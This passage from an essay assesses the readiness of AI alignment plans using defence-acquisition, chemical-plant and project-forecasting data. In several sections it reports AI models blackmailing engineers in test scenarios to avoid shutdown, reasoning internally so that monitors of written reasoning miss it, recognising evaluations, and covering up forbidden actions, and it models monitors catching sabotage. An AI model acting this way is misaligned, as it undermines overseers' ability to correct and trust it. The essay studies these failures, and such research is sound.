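| All at level 6 or above | 23% | 18.8% |
| At least one below level 6 | 77% | 34.6% |

The total cost per weapon, including production, rose by less than 1% in programmes that met the level 7 standard and by nearly 27% in the others.

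The table also allows a rough estimate of cost growth for the 13% of programmes that met the Department's standard but not GAO's. If every programme counts equally, this group must have averaged about 30% to bring the combined figure up to 18.8%. That 30% is close to the figure for programmes with much less mature technologies. On these numbers, a programme gained little from reaching level 6, and nearly all the benefit came with level 7. The groups are small, though. Ten per cent of 52 is about five programmes, so one or two unusual ones could change these averages considerably.

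Programmes that entered development with immature technologies tended to still have them at later stages. By the design review, when engineers should have settled the design, only 43% of programmes had matured all their critical technologies. A third still had not done so when officials decided whether to begin production.

The extra costs also tended to appear late. Among 29 programmes that had completed development, costs grew by 28.3% in total, but only 8.5 percentage points of that came before the average design review, about halfway through. An assessor at that point would have seen less than a third of the eventual overrun. In 2006, another 16 programmes had not yet held their design reviews. All had started with immature technologies, and most had not yet reported a significant cost increase.

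One of the worst cases was the Space Based Infrared System High, a set of missile-warning satellites. The Air Force first planned to buy five for about $816 million each, but later cut the plan to three at about $3.4 billion each. GAO says the cost grew partly because technologies and design components matured late.

The pattern persists twenty years later. The Department of Defense now has a fast track, the "middle tier of acquisition", for programmes meant to produce a prototype or a usable weapon within five years. According to GAO, 18 of the 40 programmes that joined it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies, some of them at level 3 or 4. GAO tracked the technologies of eight current programmes and found that seven still had immature ones. Nine programmes that joined since 2018 with several immature technologies had made only limited progress in maturing them.

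The programme to put new engines on the B-52 bomber began on the fast track but now expects to deliver its first usable aircraft 14 years after it started. Two hypersonic missile programmes with immature technologies have delayed the end of their fast-track phase by at least a year.

Eleven programmes joined the fast track without identifying their critical technologies. One was the Army's XM30, an infantry combat vehicle. The Army named the critical technologies seven years after the programme joined, and then found that several were immature. An alignment plan that doesn't list its parts could also discover too late that some of them aren't ready.

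### Does immaturity cause the overruns?

The two groups in the 2006 comparison probably differed in more than readiness. A programme to build a weapon that does something no weapon has done before will usually need new technologies. It will usually also be hard because the design is unfamiliar, the contractor has less experience, and the requirements may be unrealistic. GAO's comparison of averages can't separate the effect of immature technology from the effects of these other difficulties. The same problem applies to GAO's good example in 2026, the F-15EX fighter, which joined the fast track with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. The F-15EX is an updated version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, so its development was always likely to go better than that of a hypersonic missile.

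Cost growth also reflects errors in the first estimate. A team that used immature technologies but budgeted generously for problems would show little growth. Some of the gap between 4.8% and 34.9% may therefore come from estimates that were too low, either because the estimators failed to allow for immaturity or because they expected to lose the contract if they did.

Still, immature technology could plausibly cause overruns by delaying design work and forcing redesigns. Engineers can't finish designing a satellite until they know how heavy its sensor will be and how much power it will draw. If the sensor turns out heavier than expected, they have to redesign parts they had already finished. GAO describes problems accumulating this way, with a gap in one kind of knowledge delaying the next. I think immaturity causes some of the overruns, though we can't tell from the figures how much.

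The cause hardly matters for a forecast, because plans to align superhuman AI are both immature and extremely ambitious, so they resemble the worse group either way. It matters more when deciding whether to wait. If immature technology is the problem, testing the parts properly before relying on them should help. If ambition is the problem, the plan will stay difficult even after every part has passed its tests.

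The GAO record is mostly about costs and delays. In 2006 GAO accepted that the United States eventually gets superior weapons, but at a higher price and in smaller numbers than planned. The 34.9% cost growth is therefore not evidence that immature technologies rarely work. The delays are more relevant to AI than the costs, because a safety plan has to be ready in time.

### The operating environment is the model

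An alignment technique may lose readiness even if it stays the same, because developers keep replacing the model it works on and the conditions under which it was demonstrated no longer exist. In contrast, an aircraft part that can withstand a thunderstorm this year can withstand one next year.

This happened when models began to do a different kind of work. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat, but not for a model that could read a company's email and send messages by itself.

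The researchers considered whether some part of training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. In situations that training didn't cover, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. Nobody had checked the technique's readiness level for agents, which was about 5, compared with 9 for chatbots.

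A technique can also lose readiness without changing, because the model becomes more capable. For example, developers look for signs of bad intentions in the reasoning that models write out before they answer. This works only if the models write out the important reasoning, which some newer models need to do less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

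Unlike aircraft, models can also learn about their tests. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 because both were trained on text collected before Anthropic published the blackmail tests. A later model might recognise the scenario, and then its good behaviour would be weak evidence of how it acts elsewhere.

For weapons programmes, GAO normally requires readiness level 7 before it calls a technology mature, but it accepts level 6 for satellites because nobody can easily test them in space. Researchers who want to align superhuman systems are in a similar position, since they can't test on such a system before one exists. But satellite engineers know what space is like, so they can reproduce its vacuum, cold and radiation in a chamber and be fairly sure that nothing important is missing. Alignment researchers who use today's models as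 a stand-in for much more capable ones have to guess which differences will matter.

### How far alignment training carries over

If alignment training taught a model to behave well in general, a new environment would matter less. The evidence so far is mixed, and the most detailed comes from Kutasov and colleagues.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled these tests, in which the assistant always resisted the temptation. The rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of such examples to about 1%.

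Training on near-copies of the tests improved the model's results on those tests but did not produce the same improvement in a broader audit of its behaviour. A released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the same weakness. After training on such examples it almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on the test can therefore leave developers worse informed, because the fault remains and the test no longer reveals it.

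Examples that looked quite different from the tests worked better. In these, a user asks the assistant for advice about an ethical dilemma, and the assistant explains what it recommends and why. The model never has to resist a temptation itself. A set of these conversations reduced misbehaviour in the tests as much as the large set of near-copies did, though it was one twenty-eighth the size, and the resulting model did best in the broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

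The team also trained a model on texts about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. This matters for a plan with several parts because the later training could have undone the effects of the earlier training.

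Other work suggests that fixes can still work on a larger model, so changing the model doesn't necessarily erase their readiness. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained. But all ten faults already had public benchmarks, and a larger model doesn't necessarily use new tools or reason in a new way.

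Lindsey is less encouraging. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. I doubt that this overturns the earlier result from Kutasov and colleagues, even though Lindsey works at the same company as Kutasov and wrote seven months later. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their training data and found large differences between them, and the results that attracted attention came from the best versions. Lindsey may be describing what usually happens. If so, training can carry over, but a developer can't assume that a particular attempt will until somebody has tested it in unfamiliar situations.

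Kutasov and colleagues have used these methods on every released Claude model since Opus 4.5 and have seen improvements, but they have no systematic evidence of how the methods will work as models become more capable. Similarly, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but says he is still very worried about later ones.

### Rating three techniques

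The ratings below are judgements, and another assessor could reasonably move most of them by a level.

**Training a model on the reasons for good behaviour.** This technique is at about level 7 for the AI assistants of 2026. Anthropic already uses it in released models, but level 9 requires success in operation, and Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. For systems far more capable than people, it is at level 4. Researchers have tested it on small and medium-sized models, in scenarios they wrote themselves.

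The readiness rating for **monitoring a model's written reasoning** depends almost entirely on the model. Level 8 or 9 would be fair if the model can't solve hard problems without writing out its steps and a monitor has caught real misbehaviour by reading them. For Claude Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, I would say 6, because the method still catches some things, but the evidence from earlier models overstates how much. If a model did all its important thinking internally, a monitor couldn't read any of it, however well the method had worked on earlier models.

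**Reverse-engineering a neural network** means breaking it into understandable components and explaining how they produce its behaviour. This is at about level 3, since researchers have understood pieces of networks but not a whole frontier model. Lindsey says that this was once the main focus of Anthropic's interpretability team, but that over the past year the team has moved towards work that can help within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a similar change there. With two leading teams turning to other work, a quick rise from level 3 is less likely. This doesn't prove that the original goal is impossible, and Lindsey's main reason for the change is that current models urgently need attention.

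Other uses of interpretability are more mature. Anthropic's team has used it to investigate why models misbehaved in real incidents, which would put that use at level 6 or 7. Interpretability therefore has no single readiness level, and a plan that relies on it has to specify what it will use it for.

A useful rating includes the model, the setting and the date, for example "level 7 on Claude Opus 4.5, as a coding assistant, May 2026". When a new model comes out, the assessor should lower the rating to the level the remaining evidence supports until somebody repeats the tests. Retesting an alignment technique is quicker than retesting a weapon, but if a plan covers several generations of models, its techniques must pass again for each generation, and each pass is a separate condition for the plan's success.

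Microscope AI is a plan to learn from a model's internals without letting it act. Training the predictive model is at level 9, but the tools for extracting its knowledge are at level 3 at best. GAO's practice is to show the least mature technology, which would put the whole plan at level 3 at best. Anyone who gives the plan a good chance of being ready within a few years needs to explain how the extraction tools will get through the middle levels, where many weapon programmes have stalled.

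## What each additional new part does to a combined system

A readiness level describes one technology, but a conjunctive plan also needs its technologies to work together. Chemical plants provide unusually good evidence on this because material flows from one step to the next, several steps may be new, and the owner can measure the final output.

In 1978 the research organisation RAND began studying first-of-a-kind plants for the US Department of Energy, which wanted to know what to expect from factories that would make liquid fuel from coal and oil shale. Companies had built too few of those to analyse, so *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) used similar plants from the chemical, oil and minerals industries. Thirty-four companies supplied over 400 items of data on each of 44 plants in the United States and Canada.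 Collecting the data took a company about six months and $10,000 per plant. The companies had the final say on which plants to include, though RAND asked them not to pick any plant just because its costs or output had missed expectations.

### What RAND counted

The study divided each plant into blocks, which are steps that change the material chemically or physically. A block may contain several large pieces of equipment. It counted as new if it contained technology that nobody had used commercially, even if that technology had worked in a pilot plant, a small version for testing. The average plant had between five and six blocks, of which 1.7 were new.

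Performance meant a plant's average output in months 7 to 12 after start-up, as a percentage of the output it was designed for. The first six months didn't count, because plants need time to fix ordinary faults. Companies usually plan on 85% to 95%. The 43 plants with performance data averaged 72%, and 22 failed to reach 85%. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94%, while the 34 with at least one new step averaged 66%.

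Merrow and colleagues then looked for the equation that best predicted output:

Output = 85.77 − 9.69 × (new steps) + 0.33 × (balances known) − 4.12 × (waste difficulty) − 17.91 (only if the plant processes solids)

"Balances known" is the percentage of heat and mass balance equations that came from data on real plants and not from theory. These equations describe how much energy and material enters and leaves each step, and engineers use them to size every vessel and pipe. "Waste difficulty" is a rating from 0 to 5 of how much trouble waste handling caused during development. The regression equation has an R-squared of 0.90, so it accounts for 90% of the variation in output among these plants.

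A plant that processes liquids and has average values for the other two variables (54% of balances known and a waste difficulty of 2) has a predicted output of 85.77 − 9.69 + 17.82 − 8.24, or about 86% of design capacity, with one new step. With four new steps, its predicted output is about 57%. For an otherwise identical plant that processes solids, the two figures would be 68% and 39%.

### Steps, flows and combinations

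In the equation, each new step reduces output by the same amount. Merrow and colleagues also tried logarithmic and other curved equations, but the straight line fitted best. There are two reasons not to read this as contradicting the earlier advice to multiply the probabilities of a plan's parts.

One reason is that 43 plants are too few to really tell whether the losses from new steps add or multiply. The plant in the example would produce about 95% of capacity with no new steps, and the first new step reduces its output by roughly a tenth. If every later step also removed a tenth of what was left, four new steps would leave 62%, compared with 57% in the equation, which adds the losses. That gap of five percentage points is smaller than the equation's typical error of about nine. The other reason is that the equation predicts how much a plant produces, not the probability that it works.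 A plant that stands idle for half of every month still produces half its full output.

The number of new steps predicted output better than the share of steps that were new (the correlations were −0.67 and −0.51, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). Merrow and colleagues think the number matters more because the steps run continuously, so a breakdown in one can stop all the others. After they accounted for the new steps, the total number of steps made no difference. So a long chain of proven steps was fairly safe, but three or four new steps were a problem in a plant of any size.

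Knowing the flows between steps mattered about as much as the number of new steps. Going from knowing none of these flows to knowing all of them adds 33 percentage points to the predicted output, enough to offset more than three new steps. The number of new steps alone explains about 45% of the variation in output, and adding knowledge of the flows raises this to 80%. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the two variables to measure the same kind of novelty. Their best guess was that knowledge of the flows reflects where in the plant the new step is. Engineers can know almost all the flows from experience if only the last of ten steps is new, but if the first step is new, they have to guess what each of the other nine will receive.

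New combinations of proven steps seemed to matter much less. Their correlation with output was −0.29, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in ten, and including them did not improve the equation. The researchers had expected these combinations to cause trouble at least occasionally.

Later data suggest that they were right to expect this effect, which RAND's sample was probably too small to show. Merrow went on to found the consultancy Independent Project Analysis (IPA), which has records of nearly 1,300 large industrial projects with some new technology. About half of these only joined proven steps in new ways. *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects* (Merrow, 2024) reports that each new combination is associated with a loss of 4.7% of design capacity in months 7 to 12, after allowing for any new steps. Each is also associated with a 2.5% fall in the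 balances known from earlier plants. Merrow suspects the real fall is larger, because teams often discover later that their figures were unreliable. If the capacity losses add up, a plant that joins five proven steps with four new links would lose about 19% of its design capacity, even with no new technology.

### How far to trust the equation

The R-squared of 0.90 probably overstates how well the equation would predict new cases, because the researchers chose the four variables that worked best together from a long list and checked the result on the same 43 plants. Engineers also rated the waste difficulty after the plants had started up, and might have remembered more trouble at plants that went on to perform badly. Outsiders can't recheck any of this because the companies supplied their data in confidence.

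The sample also excludes plants that companies abandoned before they had run for a year. If companies more often abandon plants with many new steps, the true loss per step is larger than 9.69 points. IPA's *The Lost Art of Technology Innovation in the Process Industry* shows that start-up times grow with the number of new steps, but its averages also exclude plants that never reached steady operation.

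The loss per new step varies even within the process industries. In the 2024 data, each new step reduces output by about 2.6% of the planned amount in plants that process liquids and gases, and by nearly 8% in plants that process uniform solids. With mixed solids, such as household waste or raw ore, plants with three new steps produced less than half of what their owners had planned. RAND's equation applies a fixed penalty for solids, whereas in this data solids increase the loss from every new step. The loss per new step also more than doubled when some of the people a project needed were not on the team from the start.

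RAND later tried the method on a design for a magnetohydrodynamic power station, which would generate electricity by passing hot gas through a magnetic field. Hess, Merrow and Pei (1987), in *An Application of the Pioneer Plants Study Methodology*, judged the results reasonable but concluded that wider use on advanced power plants would require further analysis and data from four to six more projects. AI systems are far less like chemical plants than power stations are, so the equation is not a reliable way to evaluate an alignment plan.

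### When to test everything together

A company with several new steps can test them separately or build an integrated pilot plant, which runs the whole process at a small scale. RAND found no relationship between companies' test facilities and how their commercial plants performed, although missing data hampered that analysis. IPA has since identified four features that make an integrated pilot more necessary:

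- many steps linked in a continuous chain;
- many new steps;
- a recycle stream, which sends material from a later step back to an earlier one;
- solid raw material, especially if it varies.

The recycle stream is the clearest example of why separate tests can mislead. An impurity too small to matter in one pass can build up when the same material goes round hundreds of times. An engineer who tests each step once, with fresh material, won't see the buildup.

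Merrow compares integrated pilots with cheaper units that test only the steps where the novelty lies.

| | Integrated pilot | Partial unit |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost | $15 million | $8 million |
| Average time from planning through start-up | 29 months | 28 months |
| Provided the essential data | 70% of the time | 40% of the time |

Dividing the cost by the success rate gives about $21 million per success for the integrated pilot and $20 million for the partial unit. The partial unit saves little on average, and a company that has to repeat it loses more than two years. This comparison is rough, because companies presumably choose partial units for different problems. Even the integrated pilots failed to deliver the data three times in ten.

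A pilot also has to run on realistic material. One company in Merrow's paper planned to recycle a type of plastic and skipped the pilot because the chemistry had worked so well in the laboratory on simulated waste. Real waste plastic contained cigarette butts, dirt and chewing gum. Partway through the commercial project, the company found a contaminant that its process couldn't handle, and it had to stop and build the pilot.

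Another team tried to make up for missing data with safety margins. It was designing a large biofuel plant from laboratory results, so it added a second reactor in case the first clogged, and extra catalyst in case of contamination. Late in the design, the engineers realised they still couldn't work out the heat and mass balances, and paused the project indefinitely. Extra equipment helps when the size of a problem is known, but this team didn't know what would flow through the equipment.

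Merrow says that companies never build a pilot plant for a new combination of steps if every step is already proven. The commercial plant is then the first real test of the combination.

### Scoring the links

Engineers have also tried to rate the links between parts directly. *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2009) argues that readiness levels for single technologies miss the connections between them. Its example is NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, which was lost partly because two technologies that had passed separate evaluations used different units. One used metric units and the other English.

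Sauser and colleagues propose integration readiness levels, which score each link from 1 to 9. At level 1, engineers have identified how two technologies will connect. At level 3, the two can exchange data that both can interpret, and at level 4 there is a check that the data received match the data sent. Level 6 includes labelling the units, the step that the Mars mission needed. By level 7 the link meets its requirements for performance and reliability, and at level 9 it has worked in real operation. According to Sauser and colleagues, many failed integrations never get past level 3 because people assume that two technologies that can exchange information are fully integrated. The version in Popovich's *The TRA Tool* (2025) adds a level 0 for no integration and defines the middle levels by where the link has been tested, much like the scale for technologies.

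Sauser and colleagues also combine the two scales into one score for the whole system. They first divide every level by 9. The score of part *i* is then

S(i) = [sum over *j* of L(i,j) × T(j)] ÷ n(i)

T(j) is the readiness of part *j*, and L(i,j) is the readiness of the link between *i* and *j*. The sum has n(i) terms, one for part *i* itself, with a link of 1, and one for each part connected to it. The system's score is the average over all its parts. In an invented naval example with 20 technologies, one technology at level 9 scores only 0.58 because both of its links are at level 5. A list of technology levels would not show these weak links.

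The average for the whole system is much less useful. Suppose ten parts form a chain in which every part and link is at level 9, except for one link in the middle at level 1. The two parts next to that link score 0.70 each and the other eight score 1, so the system scores 0.94. Sauser and colleagues suggest that a score of 0.90 or more corresponds to a system in operation. Yet engineers have only described this system's middle link on paper, so nothing can pass through it.

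Kujawski (2013), in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, makes the more basic objection that both scales only put levels in order, so multiplying and averaging them gives results with no clear meaning. Popovich, a spacecraft engineer, doubts that a single number can describe even one link if it has several aspects, such as mechanical and electrical ones. He also thinks that rating a system by its least mature technology is too simple, because it leaves out the links.

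An assessor can avoid most of these problems by listing each link's level and looking at the lowest one instead of an average, as with single technologies.

### Counting steps and flows in an alignment plan

By RAND's standard, a step in an alignment plan would be new if nobody had yet used the technique in a released model of the intended kind. Good results on a small research model would count as a pilot. Most alignment plans would then consist largely of new steps, whereas the RAND plants averaged fewer than two. The plants that produced less than 40% of capacity typically had four or more new steps and little data on their heat and mass balances.

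The parts of an alignment plan are harder to count, though. A chemical engineer can count the blocks on a basic diagram of the process, because each block does something physical to the material. Alignment techniques have no natural boundaries like these, so two assessors may well get different totals for the same plan. They should at least count the parts of rival plans in the same way.

The parts of an alignment plan mostly pass each other judgements, data and altered models. For example, people's ratings go into training, and training passes a changed model to the people who monitor it. Measuring one of these flows means finding out, on real models, how often what is passed on is wrong and how those errors affect the next part. Microscope AI has at least two flows to measure. Developers need to know how often the transparency tools fail to detect optimisation, and the people who use the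 extracted knowledge need to know how much of it is false. A team could improve the tools for years without measuring either error rate.

Researchers have measured some flows. Kutasov and colleagues tested a link between two parts when they checked that the benefits of their constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning. But the model is like the first step in the plant, and developers replace it every generation. If RAND's guess about position is right, the first step is the worst place for something new, because everything measured downstream may change at once.

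An integrated pilot would mean training a smaller model with every part of the plan in place, then letting people use it for real work. The recycled plastic case is a reason not to rely on test scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves. An alignment plan also has the equivalent of a recycle stream wherever a model's output becomes training data or evidence for the next model. Errors could build up over several rounds, and testing a single round would not reveal them.

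### When partial performance has no value

The biggest difference is that a safety technique that does 57% of its job may be worth very little, while a plant that runs at 57% of capacity can still sell what it makes, even if its owner loses money.

The table below gives the probability that the plant from the earlier example reaches a required output. It assumes that the equation's errors follow a bell curve with a typical error of 9.3 points.

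| New steps | Predicted output | Chance of reaching 50% | Chance of reaching 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | over 99% | 87% |
| 1 | 86% | over 99% | 53% |
| 2 | 76% | over 99% | 17% |
| 3 | 66% | 96% | 2% |
| 4 | 57% | 76% | 0.1% |

Output falls by the same amount with each new step. If the owner needs only half the capacity, the first two new steps hardly matter. If the owner needs 85%, those two steps cut the chance of success from 87% to 17%, a steeper drop than multiplying by 0.9 for each step. The exact figures mean little outside this sample, but the same pattern would appear wherever output falls steadily and has to stay above a fixed level. An assessor therefore can't conclude from RAND's straight line that each new part of an alignment plan does only modest damage.

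Whether a plan has such a requirement depends on the setting. Suppose a monitor catches 57% of a model's attempts at sabotage, and its misses are independent. If the model makes ten attempts and one miss is enough for a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.57^10, or about 0.4%. But if each attempt can do only minor damage, and catching one leads the developers to withdraw the model, the same monitor is quite valuable, because it would probably catch the model within the first two attempts. Buhl and colleagues limit their safety case to work where a few mistakes do little harm, which makes it more like a chemical plant. Usefulness parts can also be worth having when they work only partly. A tool that extracts half of what a model knows about chemistry would still help chemists.

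Failure is also easier to see in a plant than in an AI model. The plant's owner knows every month how much it produced, and because matter and energy are conserved, a mismatch between what enters a step and what leaves it shows that some measurement is wrong. No conservation law applies to a model's goals. A model that had learned the wrong goals might behave well in every test and look like a success to its developers.

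RAND expected later plants of the same type to perform markedly better than the first, as long as their designers waited for the first to run and applied what they learned from it. Alignment researchers can do the same with models too weak to cause a disaster, and more cheaply than a chemical company can. This is harder with the first model that could cause a disaster, because the plan's first full-scale test on that model would also be its first real use.

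## Forecasting from past overruns when there is a deadline

Readiness levels and counts of new steps both require an assessor to examine the details of a plan. In reference class forecasting, the assessor instead looks at how comparable finished projects turned out and expects the new project to turn out much the same.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long they expected the work to take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools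 rarely used the result.

The expert knew about the other teams when he wrote down his first estimate, but he was thinking about this team's tasks (the "inside view") and not about what usually happens to such teams (the "outside view").

### The three steps

1. Choose a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new one.
2. Find out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
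3. Place the new project in that distribution and correct its estimate.

Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, did this for the British Department for Transport. His class for roads contained 172 finished projects. Costs overran by at most 10% in 40% of them, and by at most 32% in 80% of them. These figures give the "uplift", the amount to add to a budget for a chosen risk of exceeding it. For a 20% risk, the uplift is 32%.

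| Accepted risk of an overrun | Uplift for a road | Uplift for a railway |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% |

A planner who estimates £100 million for a motorway and will accept a 20% risk of overspending should therefore ask for £132 million, without having to predict what will go wrong. Flyvbjerg allows a smaller increase only if the planner has evidence of estimating better than the earlier projects' planners did.

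### What the records contain

Flyvbjerg has kept collecting project outcomes. Dan Gardner, who wrote a book with him, told Mind Tools that the database holds more than 16,000 projects, from highways to Olympic Games. In their summary for the Next Big Idea Club, they report that nearly 48% finished on budget, 8.5% on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

The chain rule applies here too. About 18% of the projects that kept to their budget were also on time, and about 6% of the projects that did both delivered their benefits. Before he had these figures, Flyvbjerg (2014) estimated in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* that one project in a thousand succeeds completely. He multiplied three chances of one in ten, as if they were independent. The later figure is five in a thousand, partly because far more projects kept to their budgets than he had assumed.

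Neither 8.5% nor 0.5% is a good starting estimate for a safety plan. A plan can go over budget and still be ready in time. The share of projects that finished on time, whatever they cost, could be anywhere between 8.5% and about 60%. The 0.5% also excludes projects that people came to value, such as the Sydney Opera House, which cost 1,400% more than planned.

Average overruns can mislead as well. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compares estimated and actual costs for 4,677 IT projects. The median project cost what its planners expected, but projects cost 1.8 times their estimates on average. The largest overrun was on a small software job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000, about 280 times the estimate. That one job accounts for 0.06 of the 1.8.

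The distribution has a fat tail, so extreme overruns are much more common than a bell curve would predict. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the fitted curve implies that about 41% cost more than four times their estimate, and about 41% of those cost more than eight times. With a tail like this, the usual measure of spread never converges as the sample grows. In the most extreme part of the tail, even the average doesn't exist, because sooner or later a new project's overrun is large enough to outweigh all the earlier ones. Adding the average overrun to a budget therefore gives little protection.

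Delays were fat-tailed too, though less so, in the 962 projects with schedule data. Under the fitted curve, a project that has already overrun its schedule has an even chance of taking at least another 35% of the time it has used so far. For a part planned to take 12 months, the median further wait is about eight months if it is unfinished after 24 months, and about 17 months if it is unfinished after 48.

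Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that links between components cause the fat tail. They simulated a system of 300 components in which one component overran and passed the overrun to every component that depended on it. Over 5,000 runs, the simulation produced a similar tail. However, they assumed that each overrun was passed on at full size, so the simulation only shows that links could be the cause. The real record is probably worse than their data, which leave out cancelled projects and come partly from firms that agreed to share their figures (29 of the 367 approached).

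### When a late part is a failed part

Dams finish 45% late on average, according to early results that Flyvbjerg reported in 2014, so a dam planned for ten years would take fourteen and a half. It could still produce electricity for decades. But a tool for detecting sabotage by an AI system doesn't help that system's developers if it arrives four and a half years after the sabotage. If competition between developers determines when capable systems arrive, a part of the plan that isn't ready by then has failed, even if it works well later. Developers can prevent that failure only by waiting for the part, which delays the system. If they don't wait, the part might still help with the next system, provided people are still able to use it after the first.

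The calculation therefore needs a date. Write P₁(t) for the probability that the first part is ready by time t, P₂(t) for the second, and so on. If the parts are independent,

P(all ready by t) = P₁(t) × P₂(t) × … × Pₙ(t)

If four parts each independently have a 70% chance of being ready in time, the chance that all four will be ready is 0.7^4, or 24%. The table extends this example to other dates, using invented numbers.

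| Year | Chance that a given part is ready | Chance that all four are ready |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 50% | 6% |
| 4 | 70% | 24% |
| 5 | 80% | 41% |
| 6 | 90% | 66% |

Each of the four teams has an even chance of finishing within three years, but the plan doesn't have an even chance of being ready until some time between years 5 and 6, because it needs all four parts. Cost overruns are easier to absorb than delays because costs add up, so a saving on one part can pay for an overrun on another. A team that finishes a year early doesn't speed up the other three unless its members can help them.

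Suppose instead that three parts each have a 95% chance of being ready and the fourth has a 40% chance. The chance that all four are ready is then 34%. Making the first three certain would raise it only to 40%, while improving the fourth to 70% would raise it to 60%. Extra people and money should go to the part most likely to finish last, if planners can identify it.

The parts also have to be joined once they exist. If that takes a year, meeting a deadline in year 5 requires having all four parts by year 4, which lowers the chance from 41% to 24%. The 24% still assumes that the parts' delays are independent. If the delays are related, four parts that each have a 70% chance of being ready by year 4 could have a joint chance anywhere from 0 to 70%.

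The deadline is uncertain too. If capable systems are equally likely to arrive in year 2, 4 or 6, the plan's chance of success is the average of 0.8%, 24% and 66%, or about 30%. Nearly three quarters of that comes from the year 6 case. A plan with many unfinished parts depends largely on having plenty of time, and its authors should say so.

### Which past projects are comparable?

Flyvbjerg thinks the outside view helps most with projects that are new to their planners but use well-known technology. He accepts that it is harder to choose a reference class of past projects when the technology is new. We already know that motorways can be built, so their records tell us nothing about the biggest risk in alignment research, which is that a technique may never work.

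New drugs are a closer comparison in this respect. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) analyses 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023, each testing one drug for one disease.

| Stage | Main purpose | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Check safety, usually in a small group | 47.3% |
| Phase II | Look for a benefit in patients | 28.0% |
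| Phase III | Confirm the benefit in large trials | 55.0% |
| Regulatory review | Decide on approval | 91.8% |
| All four | | 6.7% |

These rates are conditional on reaching each stage, so multiplying them is correct. The hardest stage tests whether a drug that looked promising in the laboratory helps patients. An alignment technique faces a similar test when it moves from research models to the system it is meant for.

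Even so, 6.7% would be a poor estimate for an alignment technique. Companies often abandon a drug because it wouldn't sell, and a safety technique doesn't need that kind of market. The rate also varies by disease, from 4.5% for respiratory drugs to 19.1% for blood disorders, so the choice of reference class can change the forecast fourfold within a single industry. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, put the usual benchmark at 10% and warn that following drugs from phase to phase has its own biases.

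Drug companies can tolerate such odds because they don't depend on any one drug. A company with 15 independent candidates, each with a 6.7% chance of approval, has about a 65% chance of at least one approval. If it needed two particular drugs to be approved, its chance would be under half a percent. A rate like this therefore applies to a single technique, and a part of an alignment plan has a higher chance of success if several techniques could fill it.

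Drug approvals also have no fixed deadline, so they can't replace a record of timing. The closest available record is a study of medical trials by Benjamin and colleagues, in which 13.4% finished by the planned date. But trials have to recruit patients, unlike most alignment experiments. Broader records of research programmes are hard to find. Kahneman's account of curriculum teams relies on one expert's recollection, and programmes often change their aims before anyone can compare the result with the plan, as the British research agency ARIA did with its work on guaranteed safe AI.

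Fusion power has the same difficulty, since nobody has built a commercial fusion plant. *Reference class forecasting*, in which Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues review 61 papers, describes a proposal to use other projects of similar novelty and complexity. For alignment, these could include GAO's weapon programmes with immature technology and RAND's plants with several new steps. A narrower class resembles the plan more closely but contains fewer projects, so its figures are less reliable. It makes sense to try several classes and report the whole range of forecasts. If the forecasts differ widely, the assessor can't settle the matter from the records.

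### How well the method works

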